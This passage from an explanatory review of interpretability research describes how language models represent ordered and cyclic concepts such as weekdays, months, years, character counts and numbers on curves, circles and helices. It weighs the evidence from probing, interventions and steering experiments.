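Just 28 neurons do most of this work, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Feucht and colleagues measured accuracy with these neurons switched off, and again with all the other MLP neurons in layer 18 switched off. For the calendar and clock questions, the figures below cover durations of up to one cycle:

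| Task | Normal | The 28 neurons off | All others in the layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The neurons do use circles, but the circles represent numbers. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360n/T degrees. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, 4 and 14 share a position on the circle with period 10 but not on the one with period 20. The calculation therefore still relies on two-dimensional features, with periods that suit decimal numbers rather than weeks or years.

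Feucht and colleagues also point to the model's mistakes. It was always right when the month's number plus the duration was 12 or less, as in three months after June, but only 55% accurate when the answer ran past December. If the model used rotation, both cases would be equally easy. Some of the gap comes from the longer durations, which ran to 24 months, but even with durations of up to 12 months, the accuracy past December works out to about 67%. This is weaker evidence than the transfers because it depends on the model and the prompt. In the earlier experiments, Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and more than half of the questions ran past December.

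The account is also less complete for weekdays than for months. Transfers from weekday prompts to sums worked only with Monday as 5, while steering along the number circles worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Switching off the 28 neurons shows that they matter for weekday questions, but it doesn't show that the model adds weekdays exactly as it adds months.

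These findings are consistent with the weekday circle having a causal role. When Engels and colleagues changed the circle in early layers, at the token that names the day, the answer changed. Feucht and colleagues found the same circle at that token but did not repeat those interventions. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present after layer 18. This later circle matches the one that Engels and colleagues saw at layer 25, but it appears after the calculation and so can't perform it.

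The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B counts against rotation as the algorithm, but not against the circle as the way the model stores the starting day. The model could use the circle only as a label for the day. How it gets from August's place on the circle to the number 8 is still unclear. Feucht and colleagues examined only this model, so Mistral, where Engels and colleagues ran their most detailed tests, might use a different method.

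### Storing items by size

The weekday circle and the number circles both lie in planes, so a fixed linear map can recover their coordinates. Some networks store information that no such map can recover. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. Such a network stores all the information it retains in a single vector, its state.

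The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred, and marked its position by the length of the vector. Suppose the symbols A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and each position counts a tenth as much as the one before. The sequence B, C, A becomes 2 + 0.3 + 0.01 = 2.31. Rounding down gives the first symbol, 2. Subtracting it and multiplying by ten leaves 3.1, which gives the second symbol, 3. A linear probe can't extract that 3, because it can only multiply 2.31 by one constant and add another. The networks do something similar with vectors. After producing each symbol, the network receives it as input and removes its contribution from the state, which leaves the next symbol's contribution as the largest.

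Csordás and colleagues compared three explanations by trying to change stored symbols. The first gives each position its own subspace, the second gives each pair of neighbouring symbols its own subspace, and the third marks positions by size. The table shows how often each kind of change made the network produce the intended sequence:

| Size of the state | Sequences repeated correctly | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Size |
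|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Changes based on size also worked in the largest networks, which keep positions in separate subspaces. That column alone therefore doesn't prove that a network stores positions by size. The evidence is stronger for the small networks because both linear explanations fail there. In the networks whose state has 64 numbers, linear and non-linear probes that read the whole sequence at once also failed, while a probe that removed one symbol at a time was 98% accurate.

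This challenges the linear representation hypothesis more deeply than a circle does. The symbols' contributions still add together, but under Olah's definition a longer vector should mean the same feature is more intense. In these networks it means the symbol came earlier in the sequence.

The network probably marks positions by size because it lacks the space to give each symbol a separate direction at every position. That would take about 300 directions in a state of 64 numbers, while marking positions by size takes only 30. Csordás and colleagues tested no transformers, but they suggest that large language models could be similarly short of space, since these models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. The method suits only memories that a network recalls in a fixed order, because reaching a later item means removing the larger ones first.

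## Why ordered and cyclic concepts lie on curves

The small recurrent networks marked positions by size because they were short of space. The circles for weekdays and months probably come instead from how often words appear near one another in text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved this for word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. If how often two words appear together depends on the distance between them on a scale, the principal components of their vectors are waves along that scale. Months form a loop, and historical years form an open arc. The arc can bend back near its ends, so a readout can rise and then fall even though history is not cyclic.

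### Principal components

Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much a set of points varies along them. We can find them using only the dot products between the points, after subtracting the average from each point.

Let G_ij be the dot product of points i and j. A list of numbers f, one for each point, gives the points' positions along a component, up to scale, if

Σ_j G_ij f_j = λf_i.

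Multiplying the table G by the list scales the list by a factor λ. The larger λ is, the more the points vary along that component. Anything that determines the dot products between words therefore also determines the shape the words form.

### From co-occurrence to waves

Word embedding models such as word2vec learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let P_i be the frequency of word i and P_ij the frequency with which i and j appear together. Karkada and colleagues use the score

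M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / [½(P_ij + P_iP_j)],

which is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance predicts and positive if they do so more often. Earlier work had shown that word2vec approximately chooses vectors whose dot products match these scores.

Suppose each season's name appears near itself three times as often as chance predicts, near a neighbouring season's name as often as chance predicts, and near the opposite season's name a third as often. The scores, which are base-3 logarithms of these ratios, are 1, 0 and −1. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) for spring, summer, autumn and winter have these scores as their dot products, and they lie on a circle.

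The general argument assumes that the score depends only on the separation between two words, so that M_ij = C(x_j − x_i), where x is a word's position. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Space the words evenly round a closed scale from −1 to 1, where −1 and 1 are the same point, and try the wave cos(kx), with k a multiple of π so that a whole number of cycles fits. Writing a for the separation x_j − x_i,

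Σ_j C(x_j − x_i) cos(kx_j) = Σ_a C(a) cos(kx_i + ka) = cos(kx_i) · Σ_a C(a) cos(ka).

The first step works because every word on a closed scale has the same set of separations from the others. The second step expands the cosine and drops the sine terms, which cancel because C(a) = C(−a). Multiplying the table by cos(kx) therefore gives cos(kx) times a constant, so cos(kx) is a principal component. The same holds for sin(kx), with the same constant, and plotting the two waves against each other gives a circle.

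Faster waves are also components, but they usually carry less of the variation. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially, as exp(−distance/σ), the share of the variation carried by waves with n cycles is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²). With a width σ of 1, the slowest pair accounts for 59% of the variation, the next for 16% and the third for 7%. A two-dimensional plot shows only the slowest pair. In three dimensions, the first faster wave bends the circle of months into a saddle.

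### Scales with ends

On a scale with ends, a word at the edge has neighbours on only one side, so the argument above fails there. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for the exponential. With positions from −1 to 1, a width of 1 and enough words to replace the sum with an integral, the wave sin(kx) gives

∫ e^(−|x−y|) sin(ky) dy = [2 sin(kx) + (sin k + k cos k)(e^(−(1+x)) − e^(−(1−x)))] / (1 + k²).

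The second term comes from the two ends. The wave is a component only if this term is zero, which requires sin k + k cos k = 0, or tan k = −k. The smallest positive solution satisfies k = π − arctan(k). Applying this formula repeatedly from k = 2 gives 2.034, then 2.028, and the values converge to about 2.03.

The first component is therefore sin(2.03x). It peaks where 2.03x = π/2, at x ≈ 0.77, and falls to about 90% of its peak at x = 1. If the scale ran from 1700 to 2020, the readout would peak in 1984, and 2020 would get the same readout as 1948.

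The second component is roughly cos(3.29x), which is high in the middle and low at both ends. It separates 1948 from 2020. Together the two components trace a horseshoe, and the two ends of the scale stay far apart, unlike December and January.

How far the first component falls depends on the width:

| Width σ | k | Position of the peak | Readout at the end, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
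| 0.25 | 2.57 | 0.61 | 54% |
| 1 | 2.03 | 0.77 | 90% |
| 4 | 1.72 | 0.92 | 99% |

For any finite width, k is greater than π/2, so the peak always comes before the end.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, found nearly the same waves without a language model. They analysed how 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted in 2005, measuring the distance between two members by how often they disagreed. They assumed in their theory that members were spaced evenly along a left-right line and that similarity fell off exponentially with distance along it. In the real data, members formed two horseshoes, one for each party, with the most extreme members slightly inward from the tips. Archaeologists, ecologists and psychologists have also found this shape in data with a single underlying order.

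### Recovering a position from waves

A linear probe can combine waves to estimate the position x. On a closed scale, the best weights are those of the Fourier series for x:

x ≈ (2/π)[sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …].

| True position | One frequency | Three frequencies | Ten frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
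| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 1 (the seam) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance explained | 61% | 83% | 94% |

The estimates are worst near the seam, where the true position jumps from 1 to −1. A finite sum of waves is continuous, so the estimate has to pass through every value in between. Karkada and colleagues prove that the average squared error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components, but the error at the seam remains however many components are used.

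An open scale has no jump, and the probe does much better. With a width of 1, the first component explains 95% of the variance in position, but the estimate falls from 0.73 at x = 0.77 to 0.65 at x = 1. Adding the third component, the next sine wave, raises the explained variance to 99%, but the estimate still falls from 0.86 at x = 0.9 to 0.81 at x = 1. So a linear probe with a nearly perfect score can still put the last few values in the wrong order.

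### Tests on Wikipedia and language models

Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences among the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia. For pairs of months or years, the co-occurrence scores depended mostly on the time between them and fell roughly exponentially as that interval grew. They fitted an exponential to these counts and used it to predict the shapes that the words' representations would form. They then compared the predictions with word embeddings built from the same text and with activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is April".

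As predicted, the months formed a loop and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve. The theory correctly predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute sizes. One reason is that it assumes there are vectors whose dot products match the scores exactly, and no such vectors exist for the real scores.

Most departures from the predicted curves have simple explanations. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, probably because Wikipedia has many articles about them. "May" sits off the circle of month embeddings because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when computing the components. In Gemma, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations because the model reads each digit as a separate token.

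The theory also fits places reasonably well. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components varied slowly across the map in word embeddings, a text embedding model and Gemma. But the researchers had to skip Gemma's first component, which mainly reflected whether a state's name had two tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) varied the value of a concept within a fixed sentence and found curves for several continuous concepts, including some unrelated to time or place.

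Waves are weaker evidence for the theory than this agreement suggests. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss work by Shinn and warn that the principal components of almost any smoothly varying data look like waves. If neighbouring years had similar activations for some reason unrelated to co-occurrence, a plot of their components could look much the same. Checking the predicted frequencies and relative sizes is a stricter test, but it doesn't show what would happen if the text were different.

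### Removing the months' co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues came closer to such a test by setting every co-occurrence score between two months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. If the vectors had enough dimensions to match every score, they would match these zeros too, and the circle should disappear. But in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months other than May still formed a circle in the right order. Their dot products were also close to the scores the researchers had removed.

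This happens because the use of many other words depends on the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the embedding can keep only the strongest patterns in the table, and the time of year is one of them. Deleting the 144 scores between months barely changes this pattern because so many other words share it.

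To check this, the researchers built embeddings from only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the scores between months removed, and the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months were out of order. They had chosen the seasonal words by how strongly their vectors tracked the months, so it isn't surprising that they carry the information. Still, the failure with number words shows that the method doesn't produce a circle from just any vocabulary.

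The experiment shows that the circle doesn't depend on people listing months together, which changes the usual reading of the theory. A text that never mentioned two months at once could still produce it. But Karkada and colleagues tested word embeddings and did not retrain a language model on altered text, so the evidence that co-occurrence causes the curves in language models is still indirect.

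### Distances along the curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) treats a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the number of days between two dates. It assumes that each value has its own direction in activation space and that the direction changes continuously with the value. Under these assumptions, the directions for a concept with two ends form an open curve, and those for a cyclic concept form a loop.

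They also assume that for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between them. The squared gap between two vectors u and v of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), which for small d is about −2g′(0)d², so the gap is roughly proportional to d. Adding up many small gaps gives a distance along the curve that is proportional to distance in the concept, even when the straight-line distance between the curve's endpoints is not.

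In an OpenAI text embedding model, the estimated distance along the curve between two days of the year had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them. Colours formed a rough colour wheel, but their distances fitted less well. In GPT-2, years of the twentieth century were almost perfectly in order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart.

The fit was much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when Modell and colleagues measured time by log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, 1990 and 1999 are 4.7 times as far apart as 1900 and 1909. They tried this scale only after equal spacing had failed, so the result needs a test on another model. It also seems to conflict with Karkada and colleagues' assumption that only the interval between two years matters. The result and the assumption could both be right if only the interval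 matters once the timeline is stretched, or if the way recent years appear in GPT-2's training text differs from the way they appear in Wikipedia.

The two theories also disagree about very small distances. With exponential co-occurrence, the squared gap between nearby vectors is about 2d/σ rather than proportional to d². Halving a step then shortens the gap only by a factor of √2, so the measured length of the curve grows without limit as the steps get smaller. Keeping only a few slow waves makes the curve smooth, so its length stays finite. This may be why Modell and colleagues usually had to project the text embeddings onto a few principal components before the distances matched.

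Modell and colleagues suggest that the bending is useful to the model. If years lay on a straight line, a weighted sum with a threshold could pick out the years before or after some date, but not just those in the middle of the century. If they lie on a horseshoe, it can also pick out the middle. This is plausible for language models, but it can't be the whole explanation, because word embeddings bend in the same way and no later layers use them.

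### Limits of a theory built on word embeddings

A word embedding has one vector for "May", which must cover both the month and the verb, but a language model can use context to separate them. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the month names alone, "May" stayed off the circle at every layer. When they put "The month of the year is" before the name, "May" moved into its place on the circle over successive layers. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that co-occurrence counts can explain the circle but not this correction.

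The shape can also depend on the task in the prompt. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compared possible shapes for dates, durations and times of day, including lines, semicircles, circles and separate clusters. For each shape, they calculated how far apart the values should be, fitted a linear map of the activations to reproduce those distances, and tested it on examples not used for fitting.

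The best-scoring shape differed between concepts. It also changed for the same dates, depending on whether the question was about who was born first or who was born in spring. A fixed table of word counts predicts only one shape for the dates, whatever the question. But several shapes often scored almost equally well, so the best-scoring shape is not always clearly better than the others.

The theory also predicts positions only for the words, and researchers draw the curve between them. Gupta and colleagues found that weekdays behave like seven separate states, so the points in between may not represent anything in the model.

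### Other symmetries and the night sky

Moving every month forward by the same amount leaves the co-occurrence scores roughly unchanged. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to any group of operations that leaves the scores unchanged. A mathematical group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as all the rotations of a sphere. Each group has its own basic patterns, which play the role that waves play for the months.

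One of their examples is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The operations shift every chord by the same interval or turn chords upside down, which swaps major and minor. A table that stays the same under these operations needs only 19 separate numbers instead of 300, yet explains 82% of the variation in how often chords appear together. The leading plane of the embeddings arranges the chords in the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, almost exactly as predicted.

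Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, put the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" and gave them to seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They then predicted each object's position on the celestial sphere from the leading principal components, using a linear regression fitted to the other objects.

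In six of the models, the regression explained up to 65–85% of the variance, and the median error was as low as 12 to 21 degrees, not much more than the radius of a typical constellation. The activations didn't fit a flat star map, which must cut the sky along some line, and they held no consistent information about the stars' distances. The spherical structure was much weaker after prompts about other topics, such as an object's age or temperature.

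Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere. Storan and colleagues answer that it could, if the rate at which two objects appear together depends only on the angle between them. The operations are then rotations, and the basic patterns are spherical harmonics, which are waves on a sphere. The three slowest patterns are the three coordinates of a point on the sphere, so plotting them gives a sphere. The theory also predicts five faster patterns, then seven that are faster still.

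In Mistral Large 2, the first four components mostly matched the slowest patterns, the next four matched the second group, and the third group followed. The first group has four components instead of three because the first component mostly separates stars from constellations. Five of the seven models showed this order. A model that stored only the three coordinates would not need the faster patterns. But smooth variation over the sky could produce them without co-occurrence, just as it can produce waves along a line.

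The evidence from text is weaker. Storan and colleagues looked for the same structure in astronomy books and found it in four observing guides, with an average cosine of 0.55 between predicted and actual positions, compared with 0.22 when the objects were shuffled. But they had selected these four from 24 books because co-occurrence in them tracked positions in the sky, so some agreement was likely. In a sample of Wikipedia about 130 times as long, co-occurrence did not track positions in the sky at all. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text as in the four guides would give a sphere as clear as Mistral's. A large model could easily have been trained on that much text.

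A model doesn't seem to need a clear internal sphere to give accurate positions for objects in the sky. The sphere was hard to find only in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, yet that model placed more than 70% of the objects within one degree of their true positions when asked for coordinates.

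## Whether models compute with curved representations

Word statistics can put a concept's values on a curve even if the model doesn't use the curve's shape. Later layers might use only one coordinate, or treat each point as an unrelated label. The interventions on the weekday circle showed that Mistral used both of the circle's coordinates, but not what it computed with them. To find that out, researchers need to trace what individual attention heads and neurons do with a curve, then check that changing the curve changes the output.

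### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and many other texts have lines of limited width. To predict a line break, a model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits, although it receives only tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this on prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

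A linear probe after an early layer explained 98.5% of the variance in the running count. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six principal components were needed to capture 95% of their variance.

Bending the representation lets the model keep neighbouring counts apart without very long vectors. Suppose neighbouring counts must be one unit apart so that noise doesn't mix them up. The table compares three layouts, each centred on zero. In the last one, the count moves round three separate circles at once, making 1, 4 and 16 turns from the lowest count to the highest.

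| Layout of 150 counts | Dimensions | Length of the longest vector |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 74.5 |
| One circle | 2 | 23.9 |
| Three circles | 6 | 2.5 |

Length matters because transformers rescale activations to a standard size, which squeezes together points far out on a line. But when the line is bent, distance doesn't always grow with the difference in count. On the three circles, counts that differ by 5 are 3.2 units apart, while counts that differ by 9 are 2.1 apart. Gurnee and colleagues saw this pattern, which they call ringing, in Haiku. As the difference between two counts grew, their similarity fell and then partly recovered. They showed that squeezing a layout that needs many dimensions into a few always produces ringing.

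The model then has to compare the count with the line's width, which it stores on a similar curve at the token for the previous line break. An attention head weights an earlier token by the dot product of two vectors, one computed from the current token and one from the earlier token. If each character of count or width is 2 degrees around a circle, and the head's weights rotate the count forward by ten characters, the dot product is largest when exactly ten characters remain. If the model instead stored each quantity as a multiple of one vector, the dot product would just multiply them.

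| Count | Width | Characters left | Product of the two numbers | Dot product after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 80 | 10 | 5,600 | 1 |

No threshold on the product picks out the two lines of text that are nearly full. Gurnee and colleagues give this as a reason for the extra dimensions, but a straight line that doesn't pass through the origin could also work. Each activation would then contain a constant part, which would let an attention head compute the character count minus the line width. Their argument that the extra dimensions help keep counts apart is more convincing.

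In Haiku, they found attention heads whose weights line up each character count with a slightly larger line width, while a random head in the same layer did not do this. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, but several heads with different offsets together distinguish the whole range, and their summed outputs form a curve in two dimensions. Near the model's output, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, that boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

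Interventions confirmed that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. Deleting it at one early layer greatly changed predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one passage with 50-character lines, the model had reached character 42 and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, in those six dimensions only, changed whether the model broke the line.

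Gurnee and colleagues also used their account of the mechanism to interfere with it. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the passage drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

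The evidence that heads rotate the curve comes from their weights, and it is strong because the weights correctly predicted that different heads would respond most at different distances from the line's end. Moving an activation from one point on the curve to another doesn't test for rotation. The evidence also comes from only one model doing one task, which Gurnee and colleagues chose partly because models do it so well.

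### Adding numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models add numbers by rotating points around circles. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair describes a circle, and adding the linear term a stretches the circle into a helix. The four circles share the same linear term.

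To add 7 and 5 on a circle with period 10, a model would turn by 252 degrees and then by 180. The total of 432 degrees is equivalent to 72 degrees, which represents 2, the last digit of the answer. On a circle with period 100, the turns are 25.2 and 18 degrees, which add to 43.2 degrees and represent 12. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the first circle but only 3.6 degrees apart on the second, so the first circle determines the last digit much more reliably.

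They tested the helix by running a model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing the activation for that number with the helix's prediction for the right one. The table shows the largest increase at any layer in GPT-J's score (logit) for the right answer, compared with other ways of filling in the activation:

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
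|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The polynomial also describes a smooth curve, but it did less than half as well on addition, so performance depends on the functions repeating. The straight part of the helix adds little to the circles. Fitting a helix to the numbers in a random order had no useful effect, which makes overfitting an unlikely explanation. Still, the helix did worse than nine principal components on three of the five tasks, so it does not fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers.

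At the last token before the answer, a helix for a + b also described the activations well. In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 seem to build this helix, and later layers seem to turn it into an answer. Getting from the inputs to the answer by rotation requires something like cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that calculation in the model. Their evidence that the model stores the inputs and the answer on circles is much stronger than their evidence that it computes the answer by rotation.

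Nikankin and colleagues argue instead that models combine many rough rules, each carried out by particular neurons, without one definite algorithm. The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 2 follows such a rule but could do so by reading the circle with period 10. The helix for the answer also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other models. However, the neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama use circles with all four of the helix's periods, which supports the claim that the model uses circles, though not necessarily the claim that it rotates them.

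### Comparing numbers along a line

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, give the clearest example of a curve that a model mostly doesn't use. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers lay on a curve, but changing them along a single direction at layer 13 was enough to change the answer.

They then traced the calculation. One attention head copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. There it becomes a separate, nearly perpendicular direction, so the activation contains the sum

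x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are fixed directions, and f₁ and f₂ need not space the numbers evenly. Neurons in the next MLP compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons one layer later combine these into an overall verdict. Freezing just 12 neurons greatly weakened the effect of changing v₁ and v₂. Changing the two directions separately worked almost as well as changing the whole plane they span, which supports the additive form.

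The model represents which position holds the larger number, not the number itself. For example, when the researchers transferred activations from the pair (60, 10) to the pair (3, 10), the model answered 3. The model seems to handle three numbers with a similar method, again based on one direction per number.

Both this task and line-breaking involve comparing two quantities, but the precision required may explain why one model uses a straight line and the other a curve. Hindupur and colleagues chose numbers that differed by at least ten, while a single character can decide whether a word fits on a line of text. Yuchi and colleagues' probes on models of about this size could not rank numbers that differed by less than about 15%, so a single direction might fail on closer pairs. Testing Qwen on pairs such as 57 and 58 would help settle this. The experiments also show only that these directions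 are enough to change the answer. As Hindupur and colleagues say, the model might still solve the task another way without these directions.

### Following a curve with local directions

A single direction can work on a short stretch of a curve and fail further along. In the earlier arc example, where x has the activation (sin 60x°, cos 60x°), the direction from x = 0 to x = 0.5 is (0.5, −0.13). It separates those two values but gives x = 1.5 and x = 2 the same readout, 0.5. The direction that best separates x = 1.5 from x = 2 is (−0.13, −0.5), which is at right angles to the first. Several directions, each used for its own range of x, can together cover the whole arc.

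In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) fitted such a family to Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of random whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's next-number predictions closely matched that distribution. The researchers treat these predictions as the model's belief about the distribution's mean and standard deviation (its spread).

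With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve. Varying the standard deviation instead produced another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one probe vector for each of nine means, and together these identified the mean with 87% accuracy at the earliest layer and 99% at the last. The direction of the vectors changed gradually with the mean. A probe fitted to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of higher means.

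Neither result is enough to show that the activations bend. A threshold between 300 and 350 puts both 400 and 450 on the high side, so its accuracy at telling them apart would be 50% even if the activations lay on a straight line. Measuring AUROC instead would have avoided this problem.

The probe vectors could also turn even if the activations lie along a straight line, because Sarfati and colleagues left out the constant b. For example, three classes at (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on a straight line. The vectors (−0.5, −1), (0, 0) and (−0.5, 1) classify them correctly without constants, but the outer two are about 127 degrees apart. Sarfati and colleagues distinguish the shape of the activations from the shape formed by the probes that read them. Their plots and steering experiments are better evidence for the curve than the probe vectors are.

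They also tested whether the two curves add. Starting from the activations for a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, they predicted those for other combinations by adding the shift for the new mean and the shift for the new standard deviation, but the predictions did not match the real activations. If the mean and the standard deviation are separate features, this mismatch is stronger evidence against the linear representation hypothesis than the curvature is, because Olah's definition allows curved features but requires features to add. The model may instead represent the two as a single two-dimensional feature.

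### Steering in a straight line and along the curve

To steer along a curve, researchers usually average the activations for each value of a concept, fit a smooth curve through the averages and replace the model's activation with points on that curve. Straight steering instead uses points on the line between the starting and final averages. On the weekday circle, which has a radius of 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 units from the centre.

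Sarfati and colleagues tried to raise the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500 by moving its activation halfway towards the average activation for a mean of 700. As the predicted mean approached 500, the predicted distribution became much wider than it should have been. Steering along the curve raised the mean while keeping the standard deviation much closer to 100. Steering with the family of probe vectors preserved the standard deviation only for means between about 300 and 500.

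The researchers attribute the wide distributions to leaving the curve, but the model also produces wide distributions without steering when the numbers in the prompt suddenly switch from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. Its predicted mean adjusts quickly, while the standard deviation rises and takes about 300 tokens to settle. Straight steering may therefore push the model into something like a state of uncertainty that it also reaches without steering, though it still changes a property that the researchers wanted to keep fixed.

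Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along a curve with steering in a straight line in Llama-3.1-8B, using weekdays, months, letters and ages. They asked questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and grouped activations by the correct answer. Steering along the curve moved probability steadily from each value to the next, while straight steering made it jump between values that were not neighbours. Near the middle of some paths, unrelated tokens together had a higher probability than any single value of the concept. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* illustrates this with a path from Monday to Friday.

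Both methods give the same activation at the end of the path, so the comparison only covers the points before it. For someone who only wants to change Monday to Friday, the curve therefore has no advantage at full strength. Its benefit is for intermediate values, such as a mean of 500 or an age between two others. The comparison also favours the curve, because the researchers fitted the curve to pass close to the average activation for every intermediate day.

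Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, which avoids this built-in advantage. They started from the model's natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would reproduce it. These activations followed a bent path much like the curve they had fitted.

They also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities and compared distances along the two curves:

| Concept | Correlation using distance along the activation curve | Correlation using straight-line distance |
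|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both distances add up steps through the same values in the same order and would be strongly correlated even if the individual steps had little in common. The experiments also used a layer near the output, so they show that the curve is useful for controlling the model there, but not that earlier layers compute with it.

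### One curve or many features

Sparse autoencoders split a curve into separate features. In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the character count, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters. For most counts, two or three were active. Adding up their vectors reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's vector. Autoencoders of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges.

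*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways a dictionary can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the curve's subspace and stays active for every value. In shattering, each feature covers a separate stretch of the curve, and the features are rarely active together. Dilution is a mixture of the two, in which many features each cover part of the curve and their ranges overlap.

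The paper's artificial data contained circles, spheres, helices and other known shapes, and autoencoders captured them best when about four features could be active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the five types of autoencoder achieved compact capture. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupied, which is a sign of dilution. To represent calendar years, most autoencoders learned some features for decades and others for particular final digits, which became active every ten years.

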